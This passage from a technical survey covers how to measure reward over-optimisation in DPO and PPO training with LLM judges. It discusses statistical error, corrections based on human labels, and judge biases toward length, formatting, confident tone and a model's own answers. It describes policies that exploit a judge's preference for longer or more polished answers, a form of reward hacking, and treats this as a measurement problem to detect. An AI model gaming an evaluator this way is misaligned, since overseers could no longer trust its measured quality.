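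Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints works in a similar way. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs that started from the same model differed by 1.7 standard errors on a coding benchmark. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5. In an over-optimisation study, a researcher could save several closely spaced checkpoints around the expected peak and several more at the end, then compare the two averages. Rafailov and colleagues could not have done this with their five widely spaced checkpoints per run.

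Wang also warns against judging the noise by how smooth a training curve looks. All the checkpoints are evaluated on the same prompts, so the curve can't show how much it would change with other prompts.

### An example of wide intervals

Brown and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare KLQ's summaries and dialogue responses with PPO's. At each penalty strength, they used 32 prompts per dataset and had each pair judged in both orders, giving 64 verdicts per dataset. KLQ had the higher win rate at every strength on both datasets. They acknowledge that the intervals are wide, and their plot shows 80% intervals, which are about a third narrower than the usual 95% ones.

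The two verdicts on the same pair of responses are not independent, so the correct method is to average them for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 32 averages. Near a 50% win rate, treating all 64 verdicts as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points. If the judge always reached the same decision in both orders, there would be only 32 separate observations, and the interval would be ±17 points. Miller found that treating related observations as independent made the standard errors on one reading benchmark a third of their correct size.

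KLQ's consistent lead across penalty strengths is some evidence in its favour, since each strength required new training runs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every comparison used the same 32 prompts. A sample this size would be nearly useless for an over-optimisation curve, because a study with 32 separate prompts per checkpoint could reliably detect only a fall of about 35 points.

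These intervals describe the uncertainty for one judge with one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much uncertainty the choice of judge and prompt wording adds. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because the usual interval kept shrinking around a value that depended on the judge. Some of this extra error should cancel when one judge compares two checkpoints, but it remains in any claim about the height of the curve.

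A null test, which compares two samples from the same model, can reveal whether the intervals are too narrow even for a fixed judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test. In an over-optimisation study, the researcher would generate two sets of responses from one checkpoint and have the judge score both. If repeated tests give "significant" differences much more than 5% of the time, something in the calculation is wrong.

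### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose five checkpoints have the same true win rate, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3.1 points. The highest estimate will be 3.6 points above the true rate on average. With ten checkpoints the excess is 4.8 points, and with twenty it is 5.8. A researcher who compares the highest point with the last one will therefore tend to find a decline even on a flat curve. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the excess but doesn't remove it.

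The solution is to choose the peak with one set of prompts and measure the decline with another. The first stage can be small, with perhaps 256 prompts per checkpoint. In the second stage, the judge scores only the chosen checkpoint and the final one, on a thousand or more new prompts. This can confirm a decline in that run, but not whether another seed would show it. A stronger design uses the first run to choose which checkpoint to test, then compares that checkpoint with the final one in several more runs.

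### A turn or a plateau

Two checkpoints are enough to test for a decline, but the whole curve contains more information. The natural question is whether a curve that turns down predicts the data better than one that levels off. With w₀ as the starting win rate, a suitable pair is

w(d) = w₀ + d(α − β log d) and

w(d) = w₀ + A(1 − e^(−d/c)).

Each formula has two constants besides w₀, so neither is more flexible. In the second formula, A is the total gain and c sets how quickly the policy approaches it.

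The two curves can be almost identical up to the peak. In the earlier example, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05, the first curve peaks at d = 7.4. With A = 0.37 and c = 2, the second curve stays within about 1 percentage point of the first up to that peak. The gap is only 2 points at d = 10, but it grows to 6 points at d = 12 and 15 points at d = 15. Extra checkpoints near the peak therefore barely help to distinguish a turn from a plateau, and a study should use much of its judging budget on checkpoints well beyond the peak.

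A fair test fits both formulas to some of the data and compares their predictions for the rest. The held-out data should be whole runs or the far end of the curve, because a checkpoint in the middle of a run is easy to predict from its neighbours. To see how much the result depends on the prompts, the researcher can resample them with replacement, keeping all the verdicts for each prompt together, and refit both formulas. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the formula with a downturn predicts better.

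The three formulas that Rafailov and colleagues compared can all turn down, so their comparison doesn't test whether there is a hump at all.

The position of the peak can also be very uncertain even when the curve fits well. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small error in α/β greatly changes the estimated peak. If α/β is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. If it is 2.7 or 3.3, the peak is at 30 or 100 nats. An interval for the peak is therefore more informative than a low fitting error. A good fit also doesn't rule out the possibility that the judge's error has grown and moved the peak.

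Failing to find a significant decline is not evidence of a plateau. If the estimated change is −2 points with an interval from −9 to +5, the data are compatible with both a serious decline and continued improvement. To claim a plateau, the researcher should decide beforehand what change would be too small to matter, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points.

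### Warning signs that need no judge

Some measures of the policy's own probabilities may also change when its responses get worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such changes in Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained these models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, using six settings for each method. To measure quality, they used a closed reward model to score the policy's answers and those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 433 prompts. They then converted each difference in score into a win probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.

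Some loss of probability on the preferred responses went with more varied output and a higher win probability, but too much was harmful. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with GPT-4 as the judge, so the pattern does not depend on one kind of evaluator. Shi and colleagues report that a quadratic fitted the relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line. This is modest evidence for a turn, since a quadratic has an extra constant to fit and a curve that levels off could also have beaten the line.

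They then identified two warning signs in the policy's next-token predictions. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and later fell, and its turning point often coincided with that of the win probability. They attribute this to the tokens of preferred responses, which start out as the most likely, losing probability during training. At first this brings their probabilities closer to those of the other candidates, so entropy rises. Once the other candidates become more likely, the policy begins to concentrate probability on tokens that people did not prefer, and entropy falls.

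With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising even as performance declined. The second sign appeared instead, a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. When this total falls, the policy chooses unlikely tokens more often, which can cause errors such as switching language mid-response. A researcher who monitored only entropy would have missed the decline in performance, so researchers need to track both.

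Both signs take little compute to measure, and because each response supplies a prediction at every token, they are much less noisy than a win rate based on one verdict per response. However, they do not measure quality. Entropy should fall when a policy learns that a question has one right answer, and Shi and colleagues note that a request for a random number calls for a wide spread of probabilities. Their learning curves also do not establish a threshold that would suit other models and datasets. They suggest using the signs to stop training early, but a researcher should first check, on runs not used to choose the threshold, how often the signs appear without a fall in win rate and how often the win rate falls without them.

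## Checking the judge against human preferences

Using more prompts and better-placed checkpoints gives a more precise measure of the judge's preferences, but only human verdicts can show whether people share them. A judge can agree with people about which response in a pair is better, about which of several systems is better, or about whether the win rate rises or falls from one checkpoint to the next. An over-optimisation curve depends on the last of these, but nearly all the published evidence concerns the first two.

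### Single pairs

For the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on Reddit summaries against those of volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates. As in their test of prompt wording, they compared three sets of summaries with those of a PPO policy at temperature 0. Two people judged each pair involving PPO at temperature 1 or DPO, and one person judged each pair involving the supervised model. The paper calls the counts in the first row "respondents", but they are numbers of judgements, made by 24 people in total.

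| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human win rate | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 win rate, longer prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, longer prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

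Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. The figures support that for single pairs of summaries, but some are weaker evidence than they look. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with them 85–86% of the time, only slightly more often than a judge that always chose temperature 0 would have.

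A higher agreement rate also doesn't guarantee a more accurate win rate, because opposite mistakes cancel out. On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people more often under the simple prompt than under the longer one, but its win rate was 11 points too low, falling below 50% when the human rate was above it. Under the longer prompt, its win rate was only 4 points too low. The percentages imply that in 200 comparisons, GPT-4 with the simple prompt missed about 41 of DPO's wins and counted about 19 wins for DPO that people did not. With the longer prompt, it missed about 37 and wrongly counted about 29, so it made more mistakes, but more of them cancelled out.

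For an over-optimisation curve, the difference between two win rates matters more than either win rate alone. DPO's win rate was 15 points higher than the supervised model's when people judged, and 22 points higher when GPT-4 judged with the longer prompt. The samples are small (the supervised model's human win rate has a standard error of 4.5 points), so part of this 7-point discrepancy may be chance. But an error of that size could create or hide many of the declines that researchers look for in these studies.

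### Rankings of different systems

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by prompting several language models in different ways. On individual pairs of responses, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a held-out person. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

They then compared two complete pipelines. In one, simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the finished models, and in the other, people did both. The two pipelines ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when only the systems the researchers had trained themselves were included. Two pairs of systems swapped places, and the table gives their win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

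| System | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Supervised model, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised model, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The PPO row describes two different models, one trained on simulated preferences and one on human preferences, so its reversal in rank with ChatGPT may come partly from training. The supervised models used no preference data, so both groups judged the same models, and the reversal there must come from the evaluation rather than training. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, though, so this reversal could be due to chance.

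A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for an over-optimisation study than it sounds. The human win rates ran from 6.5% to 69.8%, and most judges can order systems that far apart. Spearman's correlation can also stay high when a judge puts the peak in the wrong place. With five checkpoints, a judge that swaps the best and second best still scores 0.9. A judge can also agree with people on single pairs and still produce the wrong curve. One GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the noisier annotators did, but failed to reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human feedback.

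### Newer judges

A judge's reputation, or its accuracy on another task, is a poor substitute for testing it on the study's own responses. MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of multi-turn questions, helped to establish LLM judges and examined how well they agreed with people, but its answers average 194 tokens. Responses in the long-form benchmark by Chen and colleagues are nearly 50 times as long, and newer judges often disagreed with experts on them. Without a rubric or reference answer, GLM-5.1 had an average accuracy of 61%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 60% and GPT-5.2 46%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because a judge's tie counts as an error when the experts had a preference. GPT-5.2 was right 71% of the time about whether a long chain of reasoning ended in a correct answer, but only 33% of the time when ranking scientific surveys by content.

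Judges can also rank models in the wrong order. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* had three judges rank six older chatbots whose human ranking was known from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 100 random splits of the data, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the full human ranking 86 times, Claude Haiku 4.5's 7 times, and Gemini 3 Flash's never. Neighbouring chatbots in that ranking differed by about 6 percentage points or more in human win rate, whereas neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less.

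### Good correlation, poor choices

A common way to validate a judge is to correlate its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, one response at a time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

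Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that scores those answers lower will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

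On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better, instead of scoring each one separately, cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a fixed budget, full pairwise judging did worse than separate scores.

The choice of test pairs matters as much as the format. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at telling the good responses apart. Anyone validating a judge for an over-optimisation study should use pairs from that study rather than a benchmark with many easy pairs. The reference scores here came with the dataset and are a proxy for true quality, so the exact percentages may not hold for human votes.

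A judge can be less accurate when used to measure win rates than when used for best-of-n selection, because a win rate averages over many prompts, and errors that stay constant during training don't move the curve's peak. Researchers can use a sample of human labels to check whether the judge's errors stay constant and, within limits, to correct for them if they don't.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

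The simplest correction treats the judge like a medical test. Its sensitivity is the share of the policy's true wins that the judge also scores as wins, and its specificity is the share of true losses that it scores as losses. "True" here means according to the human labels. If w is the human win rate, the judge's expected win rate is

observed = sensitivity × w + (1 − specificity) × (1 − w).

Solving for w gives

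w = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To use it, the researcher has human raters pick the winner in a random sample of the pairs, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and counts how often the judge agrees with them on wins and on losses. If the study is meant to measure what the people who labelled the training data valued, the raters should get the same instructions as those people.

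Suppose the judge gives a win rate of 62%, and the labels show a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected win rate is 0.32/0.50, or 64%. At a later checkpoint the judge again gives 62%, but its specificity has fallen to 0.60 because it now misses more of the policy's faults. The corrected win rate is then 0.22/0.40, or 55%. The human win rate has fallen by nine points with no change in the judge's win rate.

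The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the responses. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. With 1,000 judged pairs and 200 human-labelled ones, the corrected 64% has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, compared with ±7 points from the human labels alone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must agree with people more than 85% of the time before this correction can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of seven judges met the corresponding condition on the Chatbot Arena data, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier. With few labels, correction can also make rankings worse. When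 a tenth of the Arena data served as labels, GPT-4.1 ranked all six chatbots correctly in 86 splits without correction and 46 with it.

### Why one set of labels is not enough

The correction would be cheaper if a researcher could measure sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every checkpoint. That works if the judge's error rates depend only on which response is truly better, and not on which policy wrote it. The percentages in the DPO paper suggest otherwise. They imply these rough values for GPT-4 with the longer prompt:

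| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Supervised model | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

Correcting DPO's judged win rate of 54% using the judge's error rates on the supervised model would give more than 80%. People gave DPO a win rate of 58%, so the uncorrected figure was much closer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure in a test with known answers. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The intervals around these wrong estimates excluded zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38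 on Qwen's, so the shared correction magnified an already large mismatch.

Neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike than Gemma and Qwen are, so sharing error rates between neighbouring checkpoints is less risky. The risk grows as the checkpoints get further apart along the curve, because the policy's style keeps changing. Human inconsistency adds to the risk, since two people agreed on only 65% of the DPO pairs, and people's choices become less predictable as a policy gets closer in quality to the reference answers. The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity then fall even if the judge hasn't changed.

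In the earlier example, a researcher who labelled only the first checkpoint would report 64% at both and miss the nine-point fall. The labels therefore have to cover the whole curve, including the most heavily trained checkpoints. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with an interval, along with the difference in J between models. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, that is a reason not to share error rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On one set of mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a difference of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically equal.

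### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled pairs and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on those pairs compare with its verdicts on a much larger set:

w = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on labelled pairs).

Suppose people prefer the policy in 60% of 200 labelled pairs, and the judge prefers it in 58% of those pairs and 62% of 1,000 others. The judge's lower figure on the labelled pairs suggests that they were slightly unfavourable to the policy. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by the full 4-point difference to 64%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, the best λ is a little under one half, which gives about 62%. If the judge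 is useless, λ goes to zero and only the human labels count, so a bad judge can't ruin the estimate as it can when J is in the denominator.

For that judge and a true win rate of 64%, the methods give these approximate 95% intervals from the same 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±13.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±7.4 points |
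| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±5.9 points |

The judge's thousand verdicts thus add about as much precision as 50 more human labels would. A more accurate judge would add more.

The method assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under test, so each checkpoint needs its own labels. In the biology test, Fiedler found that only PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications also assume that earlier verdicts do not influence which comparisons people label. A researcher who chooses where to collect labels after seeing the curve should collect them on newly drawn prompts.

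### Causal judge evaluation

Another approach fits one calibration and checks it on each new policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, first fit a function that predicts the human label from the judge's score and, optionally, other features such as response length. They average its predictions over a new policy's responses to estimate that policy's quality. They then collect a small labelled sample for the new policy and test whether the labels differ from the predictions on average. If they do, the researcher has to recalibrate or give up the estimate.

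For simple win-or-lose verdicts, the calibration function has two values. At the first checkpoint in the example, people prefer the policy's response in 83% of the pairs that the judge scores as wins and 34% of the pairs that it scores as losses. The judge's win rate is still 62% at the later checkpoint, so these percentages predict a human win rate of 64% there. The human labels would average 55%, and this nine-point gap would show that the calibration no longer holds.

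The test needs about 200 human labels for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point shortfall. With 50 labels the chance is only about 30%, so passing the test with a small sample is weak evidence that there is no shortfall. The test also measures only the average error, so a judge that increasingly overrates padded answers and underrates refusals could pass if the two errors cancel.

Landesberg and Narayan stress that a calibration can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because the policy changes how it writes and the judge may be biased towards the new style. Over-optimisation studies face this risk. In their experiment with five policies, the calibration carried over to a copy of the original policy, to a larger model and to a different system prompt. Their test correctly rejected it for a policy designed to be unhelpful. With labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked 99% of pairs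 of policies correctly. But those labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheaper judge can predict a stronger one, but not how well it would predict human judgements. A deliberately unhelpful policy is also easier to catch than one that drifts gradually.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adds that calibration inherits the limitations of the human labels and may not help with groups missing from the labelled data. The odd responses of an over-trained policy are one such group if only early checkpoints have labels.

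### How many labels to collect

It is sensible to collect some human labels across the whole curve, to see whether the judge's errors are changing, and the rest at the apparent peak and the final checkpoint. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 64% to 55% takes about 460 labels at each of those two checkpoints, using human labels alone and different prompts for each checkpoint. Combining the labels with 1,000 judge verdicts per checkpoint through PPI++ reduces this to about 390. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should reduce it further.

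Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 per 1,000 human labels in 2023. At that rate, 920 labels would cost under $280. Labels for longer or more technical responses would cost more, since rating them takes longer and requires better-qualified raters.

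## Judge preferences that distort the curve as training proceeds

A constant bias in the judge does not move the curve's peak, but the peak can move if the judge has a preference about something that training changes, such as the length of the answers, their tone or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. Human labels can show that a judge's errors are changing, but finding the cause takes separate tests, most of which reuse stored responses and need no further training.

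### Length

DPO lengthens answers far more than its training data would suggest. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Preferred answers average 38 tokens against 35 for rejected ones in the summaries, and 80 against 76 in the dialogue data. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, and longest under the weakest penalties.

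The researchers also found that length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward of the policy's own answers, but little or none of it for answers in the dataset. They took this as a sign that DPO exploits length outside its training data. But part of the relationship arises because each token in the policy's own answers adds a positive amount to log(π/π_ref) on average, so longer answers tend to score higher whatever the policy has learned.

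Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models with Davinci003 as evidence that GPT-4 favours length. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. This correlation is between model averages, and better models may use more unique tokens because their responses contain more information. The measure also counts only unique tokens, so repetition doesn't increase it. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4 would reward padding.

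Pairs with the same content are better evidence. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one response was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. Other pairs presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other.

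| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

If ties count as half a win, a score of +0.44 gives the longer response a win rate of 72%. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative length scores may be chance. (One passage in the paper describes a preference for concise answers in all the judges, which these figures contradict.)

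If answers keep getting longer and the judge keeps rewarding length, the policy's unearned advantage grows with d and the apparent peak comes too late. Because this advantage only grows, it can hide a decline but can't create one. If the judge penalises length instead, the apparent peak comes too early, and a policy that is still improving can appear to get worse.

Park and colleagues tracked one DPO run on the dialogue data. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers nearly doubled in length and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept rising, but the win rate did not. The researchers suggest that DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for length and then failed to learn anything subtler. That could explain the early rise. But if GPT-4 kept rewarding extra length, the answers must have been getting worse in other ways, because the win rate stopped rising.

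Another possibility is that the judge stopped favouring extra length. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and LLM evaluators in several languages, found that the preference for the longer answer weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words.

The researchers then added α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin in the DPO loss, where |y| is a response's length in tokens. When the preferred response is longer, this term already accounts for some of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. On the dialogue data, the modified run's win rate rose steadily for two epochs and finished above the ordinary run's, with responses about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence.

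This is a single run, and it doesn't show that length causes over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov and colleagues used the same correction on Reddit summaries, the win rate still declined. Park and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence, especially for summaries. This makes a curve easier to test, because a study can include policies with similar lengths but different divergences.

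### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Correcting the win rate, unlike correcting the training, changes how the study measures the policy but not the policy itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed why a correction might be needed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

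Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation,

log-odds of a win = θ + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ,

where θ is the policy's general advantage over the reference answers, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and γ is the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate. For the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo, this narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

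For an over-optimisation curve, the researcher can estimate each prompt's difficulty from all the checkpoints together, then fit the other constants separately for each checkpoint. Suppose an early checkpoint writes answers as long as the reference answers and wins 55% of comparisons. A later one also wins 55%, but its typical answer is one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient φ is 0.6. Length then adds 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, to the log-odds. Without that addition, the later win rate is about 44%, an 11-point fall that doesn't appear in the raw curve.

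Length control does not fully correct even for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. That six-point range is as large as many of the declines that over-optimisation studies look for. The estimate also becomes an extrapolation if nearly every answer is longer than its reference answer, because the data then contain few pairs of equal length.

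A more serious problem arises when a policy's failures have an unusual length. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the failures to their length and produced a corrected rate of 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. An over-trained policy could cause the same error by accident. If its failed answers are unusually long, the correction will attribute the failures to length and may hide a real decline. A sharp change in φ between checkpoints is a warning of this.

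### When the extra length is useful

Longer answers often contain more information, so correcting for length can remove real quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They gave GPT-4 three different instructions and compared the answers with its ordinary ones.

| Instruction | Human win rate | Raw judge win rate | Length-controlled |
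|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

People clearly preferred the answers in the last row to the ordinary ones, but the corrected win rate shows no improvement. The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate in every row.

But people may reward padding too. In *PARIKSHA*, human evaluators were slightly more inclined than the LLMs to choose the longer answer. The right correction therefore depends on what the gold reward is meant to represent. If it represents the choices of human labellers, only the difference between the judge's preference for length and the labellers' is an error. A researcher who has human labels can estimate this difference by fitting the same regression to the human and LLM verdicts on the same pairs and comparing the two values of φ. If the gold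 reward represents usefulness to a reader who has to act on the answer, human preferences may need correcting as well.

Hu and colleagues proposed matching lengths before judging instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each response with a reference answer from its own range. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about 1 percentage point of the human ones.

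They used it to measure how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. In three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, DPO lengthened answers by about 80 words. It raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the standard reference answers and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against the matched ones, so most of the gain remained. However, when a policy's answers cross from one range into the next, they are suddenly compared with different reference answers, which could put a step in the training curve.

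### Style and confident tone

To separate style from correctness, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers and measured how far its Arena-Hard score fell. In one version, they changed an important fact in each answer. In the others, GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, rewrote the answers with instructions to keep every factual claim.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
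|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

One wrong fact in a long answer is easy to miss, and compression may have removed useful explanation along with the padding. GPT-4o mini is also a small judge from 2024, so the exact percentages have little bearing on current judges. Still, a judge like this would make a poor gold measure. If a policy became less accurate but stayed polished, the win rate would barely fall, while a harmless change of tone could lower it enough to look like a collapse in quality.

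Expressions of confidence or doubt can have a similar effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Most of the five judges marked answers down for both kinds of phrase, and more heavily for expressions of doubt. On one set of correct answers, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of the plain versions but only 48% of the hedged ones. The 70-billion-parameter version's acceptance rate fell much less, from 95% to 92%. Human judges based their judgements on correctness. Adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the LLM judges' preferences to a weaker model.

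If the judge favours confident answers, a policy that stops hedging during training can gain wins without getting more answers right, which delays the apparent peak. Training that teaches a policy to admit doubt may lower its win rate and produce a false decline. A preference for markdown probably causes a one-time rise in win rate that ends once nearly every answer uses it.

Formatting is easy to test for, because a short program can remove the markdown from both responses before the judge compares them again. Testing for tone requires a language model to rewrite responses from several checkpoints in one plain style, and a person to check a sample for changed facts. If a decline in win rate disappears after the rewriting, the judge was reacting to presentation.

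A decline in win rate can be real even if it comes from the judge's dislike of the new style, because users may dislike that style too. Checking whether they do requires human judgements. In Soumik's study, two annotators preferred markdown in an average of 57% of 30 pairs. Four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs, so the annotators did not share most of those judges' preference for it.

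### The judge's own answers and those of its relatives

A judge that prefers its own answers in 65% of comparisons may be biased, or it may have written better answers. The raw win rate can't distinguish the two. The solution is to have a different judge compare the same answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family, using four families of open models. Each judge compared answers from all four families, but no model judged its own output. Qwen's answers had a win rate of 62% with the Qwen judge and an average of 54% with the other three. Yi's had 50% with the Yi judge and 42% with the others. Both judges raised their own family's win rate by 7.6 points, although the raw own-family win rates make only the Qwen judge look biased. The increase was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human judgements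 of quality did not reduce the effect.

More recent models show the bias too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Each place gained is one more win against seven competitors, so this is equivalent to about 17 percentage points of win rate. All eight models showed the bias, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom.

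Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result using a task that involved no writing. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, but other judges also tended to rate the strong selectors highly. The average self-preference was close to zero after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. They also cite work by Roytburg and others that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

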